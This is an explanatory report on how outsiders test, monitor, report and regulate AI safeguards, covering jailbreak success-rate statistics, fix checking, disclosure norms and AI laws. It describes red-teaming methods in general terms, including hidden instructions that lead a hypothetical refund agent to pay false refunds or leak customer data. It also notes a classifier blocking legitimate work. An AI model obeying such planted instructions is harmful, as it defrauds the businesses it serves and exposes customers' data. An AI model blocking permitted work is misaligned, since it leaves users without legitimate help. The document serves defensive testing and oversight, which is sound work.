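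Wald's test assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout, so it suits a single round. To detect a recent rise in the rate during daily monitoring, the tester can keep a running total that gains 29 points for each success and loses one for each failure, but never falls below zero. The floor at zero prevents a long run of failures from hiding a sudden rise in the rate. The tester sets the alarm level by simulating a product whose rate never changes and finding the total that it reaches only once in, say, five years.

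### Checking a fix

When a developer says it has fixed a weakness, the tester first repeats the reported attack. If the attack now fails, the developer may have repaired the weakness or may only have taught the classifier to recognise one piece of text. To find out which, the tester tries variants: the same method in other words, in another language, spread over several messages, hidden in a document instead of an email, or applied to a different forbidden task.

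The tester should write these variants before the fix arrives and try them on the unrepaired product, because a variant that never worked can't show whether the fix works. Suppose 40 of 60 variants work before the fix. After it, the original attack fails in all 100 attempts, but 12 of the 40 variants still succeed. The developer can truthfully claim to block the reported attack, though the fix stopped only 70% of the variants that had worked.

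The tester should also repeat the regression set, in case the fix has reopened an old weakness. The harmless requests should be repeated too, because a fix can block more legitimate work, as Fable 5's new classifier did. Sometimes the developer releases the product before outsiders can check the fix properly, as happened with GPT-5.5.

Finding a weakness does little good if nobody is responsible for fixing it. In 2015, TSA set up a process to assign that responsibility, and its testers submitted nine weaknesses. According to GAO, TSA took up to seven months to decide which office should handle a weakness, and by September 2018 it had formally resolved none of the nine.

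In 2025 TSA began to let passengers keep their shoes on, and undercover auditors questioned whether its scanners could detect items hidden in shoes. The auditors tested at a good time, soon after a major change, but their result was of little use to TSA. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the Department of Homeland Security restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. Nearly five months after their report, the auditors still had no formal response.

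### A year of tests for a customer-service agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop uses an AI agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $200. The developer claims that hidden instructions make the agent pay a false refund or reveal another customer's data in at most 2% of attempts. The shop hires an outside team of two and gives them accounts that look to the developer like ordinary customer accounts, with invented orders and personal data. Before the year starts, the shop and the team agree on this plan.

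| Activity | When | Trials | Staff days in the year | Threshold for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Before the first month | Write 550 attacks and 500 harmless requests | 15 | None |
| Regression run | A random day each month | 150 attacks, once each; ten repeats of any that newly succeeds | 12 | At least three of the ten repeats succeed: tell the developer within one working day |
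| Full round | A random week each quarter | 100 attacks from the reserve, three times each, on the old and new versions; 500 harmless requests; 80 hours of new adaptive attacks | 48 | One method completes five of ten unfamiliar tasks: a person must approve every refund until a fix passes |
| After a change | Within five working days of a new model, classifier, instruction or tool | The regression set and a day of new attacks on the changed part | 12, for six changes | As above |
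| After an incident or a published attack | Within one working day | The attack and 20 variants | 4, for two events | Any repeatable success: a person must approve every refund |
| After a fix | Within three working days | The original attack 100 times, 40 variants that used to work, the regression set and the harmless requests | 8, for four fixes | Any success with the original, or more than two with the variants: reject the fix |

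The total is 99 staff days, a little under half of one full-time job. Nearly half of those days go to the full rounds, because they are the only scheduled tests likely to find something new.

The threshold for the monthly run keeps false alarms rare. If every regression attack has a 2% chance of working, about three of the 150 will work each month by luck. Such an attack has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of working in three or more of ten repeats, so the chance of a false alarm over the whole year is about 3%. The rule is good at catching an attack that suddenly works half the time but poor at catching a small rise across all 150, so the team also keeps the running total described above.

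The shop accepts a refusal rate of 2% on harmless requests, or ten in 500. It complains to the developer if the agent refuses more than 15 of the 500, which would happen by chance about one time in 20 if the true rate were 2%.

The team estimates d, the share of failures a test finds, by planting faults in a copy of the agent. If the monthly run finds 90% of the failures that involve known attacks, it detects them after an average of 18 days. If the full round finds 70% of the failures that need a new attack, it detects them after an average of 84 days. Adding a second pair of testers to each full round might raise that 70% to 90% and cut the average delay to 55 days, but it would take about 40 more staff days a year.

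The shop may prefer to limit the damage instead. An attacker who gets ten false $200 refunds a day would take $168,000 in 84 days. If a person has to approve any refunds beyond the first $500 each day, the agent can lose at most $42,000 on its own in the same time. Some honest customers would wait longer for their money, but the limit would also apply to attacks that neither the developer nor the testers thought of.

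## Reporting the results and what follows from them

In the last example, the outside team tells the developer about a successful attack within one working day. Other shops that use the same agent, their customers and perhaps a regulator also need to know, but they can't ask the team what it did, so they have to rely on a written report.

### What a report must contain

A reader should be able to judge the result and, with enough time and money, repeat the test. The report therefore needs to give:

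- the claim, both in the vendor's words and in the testable form the tester wrote down beforehand;
- the deployed configuration, with dates, and how the tester confirmed it;
- the access the tester had, and anything the vendor refused to provide;
- the threat model;
- the effort in people, hours, queries and money, both planned and spent;
- the counts of attempts and successes, with their uncertainty and the scorer's error rates;
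- the failed attempts, including methods that the tester gave up on;
- the funding, and any other ties to the vendor or its competitors;
- the vendor's right to edit: whether it saw a draft, what it could remove and what it asked to remove.

Testers may be tempted to leave out failed attempts, but doing so can make a useless method look effective. Suppose a tester tries 40 useless methods 20 times each, and an automated judge wrongly flags 3% of the failures as successes. There is about a 57% chance that at least one method will appear to succeed three or more times. If the report mentioned only that method, readers would see a success rate of at least 15% and have no reason to doubt it. A list of failures also saves the next tester from repeating them.

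In a November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues propose rules for organisations that verify AI systems. The tester would record a plan before starting and keep the results of the planned tests separate from anything found by later exploration. For each serious problem, the report should describe what evidence would show that the vendor has solved it. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a proper result. Otherwise a vendor could withhold records and still get a favourable report because the tester had found nothing wrong.

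Some evaluators already publish part of this information. The voluntary standard AEF-1 lists questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest, according to NPR. SecureBio's answers showed how little time OpenAI had given it.

### A specimen finding

A finding about the invented filter from the first section might read:

> On 4 May the vendor's website claimed that the filter "blocks 99% of attacks". The testers took this to mean that at most 1% of jailbreak attempts would get a usable answer to a forbidden request. From 5 to 16 May, three experienced testers attacked version 3.2 at its default settings through ordinary paid accounts. They had read the public documentation, and spent 180 hours and $2,000 in total, as planned. They tried 17 methods on practice requests, and 16 of these worked less than a tenth of the time. The other method got usable answers to 21 of 60 new requests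 at the first attempt (35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 48%). Two people read all 60 replies, disagreed about three and counted those as failed attempts. The filter also blocked 9 of 300 harmless requests. The testers did not try prompt injection or any language except English. A university paid for the work. The vendor received the method on 18 May and a draft on 1 June, and could correct facts but not remove findings. It accepts the counts but says few of its customers face such attackers.

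This result refutes the claim for an attacker who knows the method. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use, so the vendor's reply is reasonable but limited.

The finding doesn't describe the method, but the testers could publish a hash of the file containing the method. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so anyone who later receives the file could check that it is the one the testers used.

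### Private notice, time to fix, publication

If a tester published a working attack on the day they found it, criminals could use it before the vendor had time to respond. If the tester never published it, customers would not know about the risk and the vendor would have little reason to hurry. Software researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately, allows a fixed time for a fix and then publishes, normally whether or not the fix is ready. Under their published policies, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.

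AI flaws don't fit this routine well. A typical software bug appears every time someone follows the right steps, but a jailbreak may work only 12% of the time. An engineer who tries it five times will see nothing slightly more than half the time, and may close the report as a mistake. The engineer would need 24 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work. The tester should therefore send the vendor the success rate and the number of attempts along with the attack. The vendor has the same problem when it checks its repair, since 24 failed attempts in a row would happen 5% of the time even if it had changed nothing.

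One jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If the tester tells only one developer, its competitors remain exposed, and they become easier targets once the first company announces its fix. If the tester tells all of them, more people know about the jailbreak and the slowest company holds up publication. A common deadline is probably the best answer, though it will sometimes pass before every company has a fix.

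Publishing the details can also remain dangerous after the deadline. Once a software company issues a patch, the details mainly endanger people who haven't installed it, but an AI developer can rarely block every variant of a jailbreak and can't change the copies of a downloadable model that other people already hold. For serious harms, the tester can publish the claim, the success rates, the effort required and the general type of method, and keep the exact wording private. Readers then can't repeat the test, but a second team or a government institute such as CAISI could repeat it with the full record and publish its own count.

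Sometimes the tester can't keep the evidence. If an image model produces sexual images of children, possessing them or sending them to the developer as proof may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems warn people about this.

### What FLARE-AI found and built

Many AI researchers don't know where to report a flaw. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight passed reports on to other organisations. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53.

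Only two forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, though the organisations that receive reports said they needed this information to decide what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a tester often has to fill in several different forms about it.

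Their answer is FLARE-AI, an open-source web form that creates one report for many recipients. It works as follows:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. A yes to the third question stops the normal process, and the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities.
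3. Otherwise the form asks only the questions that fit the case. Six answers are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
4. The form suggests recipients, which can include developers, security agencies and public databases.
5. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to any of these recipients, in a format that their software can read.

FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their difficulties led to clearer terms and more answer options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

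The form should save testers a lot of paperwork. But it can't make a company reply or protect a tester from a lawsuit, and testers can easily use it to send a dangerous jailbreak to too many people. A careful tester would send such a jailbreak only to the affected developers at first, then to public databases after the deadline.

### Who can order a response

After a failed test, the vendor can fix the weakness, warn customers, restrict the product or withdraw it. The choice depends on how much an attacker gains, which the severity scores described earlier are meant to measure, and on how soon the vendor can supply a fix. A warning may be enough if customers can protect themselves, as owners of DDR5 memory can by raising the refresh rate. A restriction may be enough if a person can take over the risky step, as with the refund agent. Withdrawal makes sense when the possible harm is severe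 and nobody can limit it until a fix is ready.

The tester can recommend any of these steps but can't order them. Customers can limit or stop their own use of a product, and large customers can make a repair a condition of renewing the contract. A government's powers depend on the law. California could withdraw its approval of voting machines, but Claude Fable 5 had needed no approval, so the US government instead barred foreign nationals from using it.

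The European Union has a more direct power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission may test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and may demand access to the model and its source code. It can do this to check whether a developer has complied when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

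A law's threshold for government action matters as much as the power it grants. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic has circulated a draft US bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. A safeguard could fail every test and let thousands of people commit ordinary fraud, and the failure could still fall below that threshold.

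### Legal and voluntary duties in December 2026

The table compares the main regimes by what they require of outsiders.

| Regime | Must an outsider measure the product? | How often? | Who chooses and pays? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission may do so; developers of the riskiest models must test their own | No fixed schedule for outside tests | The Commission chooses the experts for its own tests | Requests to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall; fines |
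| Illinois SB 315 | No; an outsider audits compliance and internal controls | Every year from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor | Recommended improvements; civil penalties for breaking the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No schedule for developers | The developer, if it wants a test | No set consequence for the product |
| New York RAISE Act | No; the developer publishes its own safety documents | No outside audit | Nobody has to hire one | Civil penalties for breaking the Act's own duties |
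| White House Accord | Not clearly; an outsider assesses safety practices | No binding schedule | The company | No legal consequence |

None of the five requires an outsider to attack a safeguard on a regular schedule. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can order a real measurement and act on the result, but it may choose not to. The Act requires developers of models that pose the most serious risks to test them against attack, but then the developer is measuring its own product. NPR reports that the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them.

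Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents that the developer published in redacted form. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are.

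Such an audit can catch a developer that ignores its own rules, but an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its procedures for testing safeguards without trying a jailbreak. The Illinois law does require developers to disclose whether outsiders took part in their risk assessments. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a report, due by the time a new model is deployed, that covers "the extent of any involvement by third-party evaluators". The word "any" seems to allow for developers that used no outside evaluators.

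McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also notes that the developer hires the auditor each year. The law requires financial independence, which should exclude auditors who own shares in the company, but auditors will still want to be hired again, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. A company with billions in revenue may care more about the embarrassment of a critical audit report than about these fines.

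Two new California laws concern the testers. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a process for selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each approved organisation will report annually to the agency and the legislature. AB 1405 creates a public register that AI auditors must join by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire these testers, but the laws may help customers and courts tell competent testers from incompetent ones.

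New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Like California's earlier law on frontier AI, it mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and follow them. DLA Piper (2026) finds both laws very similar to the Illinois law, apart from the latter's audit provision.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge covers more of the leading developers than any single agreement with a tester, but it is voluntary. "Safety practices" could also mean the companies' procedures rather than their products.

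Kalkar and colleagues describe a stricter proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act. Under this bipartisan bill, introduced in July 2026, federally licensed organisations would assess the largest developers every six months. Congress had not passed it by October.

### What developers have promised in writing

Laws that require a developer to follow its own safety plan are only as demanding as the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%.

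The scores for outside testing were low:

| What the plan promises | Result |
|---|---|
| Outsiders repeat the company's tests of its models' capabilities | Highest scores: Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25% |
| Outsiders repeat its attacks on its own safeguards | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the other ten 0% to 10% |
| Outsiders can report their findings without interference | All 12 companies 0% |
| Safeguards meet a measurable standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | No company above 10% |

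Even the higher scores reflect fairly weak promises. Anthropic earned its 50% for safeguards by promising to publish evaluation materials, which would help outsiders repeat the tests but doesn't commit anyone to repeat them. OpenAI said it would involve outsiders if it thought that necessary and good testers were available. Anthropic also promised an outside review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

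Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that proposed the risk-management scheme behind the criteria, so another group might have chosen different criteria. They also scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, OpenAI scored zero on interference for its plan, but it later made an agreement with Apollo that gives unfavourable findings some protection.

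The missing numbers matter most for audits. If a developer promised in its plan that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts of a specified kind would succeed, an auditor could run those attacks and count the successes. A promise of "robust safeguards" gives the auditor little to compare a measurement with. The law may even discourage precision, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own plan, and vague promises are harder to violate.

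### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an expert body officially approved to check AI systems against stated requirements. Kalkar and colleagues accept the idea but think most current laws and bills apply it too narrowly, to a few leading developers and catastrophic risks. They want IVOs to examine finished products too. The same model may need an outside check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

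Their example is a tutoring program built on a leading AI model. An independent committee, not the company that sells the tutor, would assign an IVO with experience in education to test it. A fund financed by AI companies would pay the IVO as it completed each stage of the work. After the test, the company could correct problems or dispute the findings. The IVO would retest the corrections, a second group of experts would review any technical dispute, and unresolved problems would stay on the record.

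The tutoring company might not have the information the IVO needs, since most of it belongs to the developer of the underlying model. Kalkar and colleagues note that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside firm for data about its own algorithm and couldn't give state auditors complete or timely records. They would therefore require developers to share information with IVOs that test products built on their models.

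Results would be published at several levels of detail. The company being tested and the body that oversees IVOs would see everything, customers would see what concerned their own use, and researchers and policymakers would get anonymous summaries across many tests. The public would get a short statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. This protects trade secrets, but the public statement, as described, could omit the number of attempts, the testers' hours and the methods that failed. Without these, readers could not judge the result properly or repeat the test. The number of attempts and the hours spent rarely reveal a secret, so the public statement should include them.

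The plan also depends on bodies that mostly don't exist yet, including one to approve IVOs, one to run the fund and others to certify individual testers and validate their methods. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding requirements as the methods improve. They belong to organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they may benefit if governments require more of it. Still, several of their suggestions would limit IVOs' income. An IVO could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems it found, and it would earn no more for finding more failures.

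### Do certificates create false assurance?

A certificate can make people less careful than they would be without one. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with the credit ratings that banks bought before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency didn't give a package of loans the top rating, the bank could go to another that would. Investors relied on the ratings, and many packages of risky home loans had the highest one. Rahaman and colleagues' test shop showed a similar weakness in payment-card certification.

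An AI certificate would also go out of date quickly, and it has no room to list the attacks the tester tried. Many buyers would assume that a certified system is safe.

The danger grows when a certificate also protects a company in court. Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. California dropped this rule before passing the law. Connecticut's trial programme for up to five IVOs kept a milder version, which lets companies that pass use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. One draft federal law would also protect the IVOs themselves from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, so they would have less reason to test carefully.

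The case for requiring outside tests is strongest where companies can refuse them. Under a voluntary system, a developer with weak safeguards can refuse to invite a tester, choose a lenient one or allow too little time. Its competitors may then hesitate to accept a demanding test that could embarrass only them. A legal duty would apply equally to all large developers, and a public body could demand enough time and access. The experiment in Gujarat showed that better rules can also make paid auditors more honest.

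The objections apply mainly to a pass-or-fail label that the company chooses and pays for, and much less to a duty to let outsiders measure the product and publish what they find. Kalkar and colleagues take this approach, saying that findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", with regulators, courts, insurers and buyers deciding what to do about them. But a small business can't be expected to interpret confidence intervals, so someone has to turn the evidence into a decision. A regulator could set a minimum standard for a particular use, such as the refund agent's 2% limit, and the tester would report whether the product met it, on which dates and against which attacks.

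Even a well-designed duty to have claims independently re-measured would cost money that small developers may not have, and would increase demand for the few dozen organisations able to do the work. Governments could begin with the products whose failure would do the most damage, and with measurements that testers already know how to make, such as the hours and money an expert needs to get past a safeguard. A compulsory certificate would do more harm than good for properties that nobody can measure reliably yet, because testers would have to issue it anyway.
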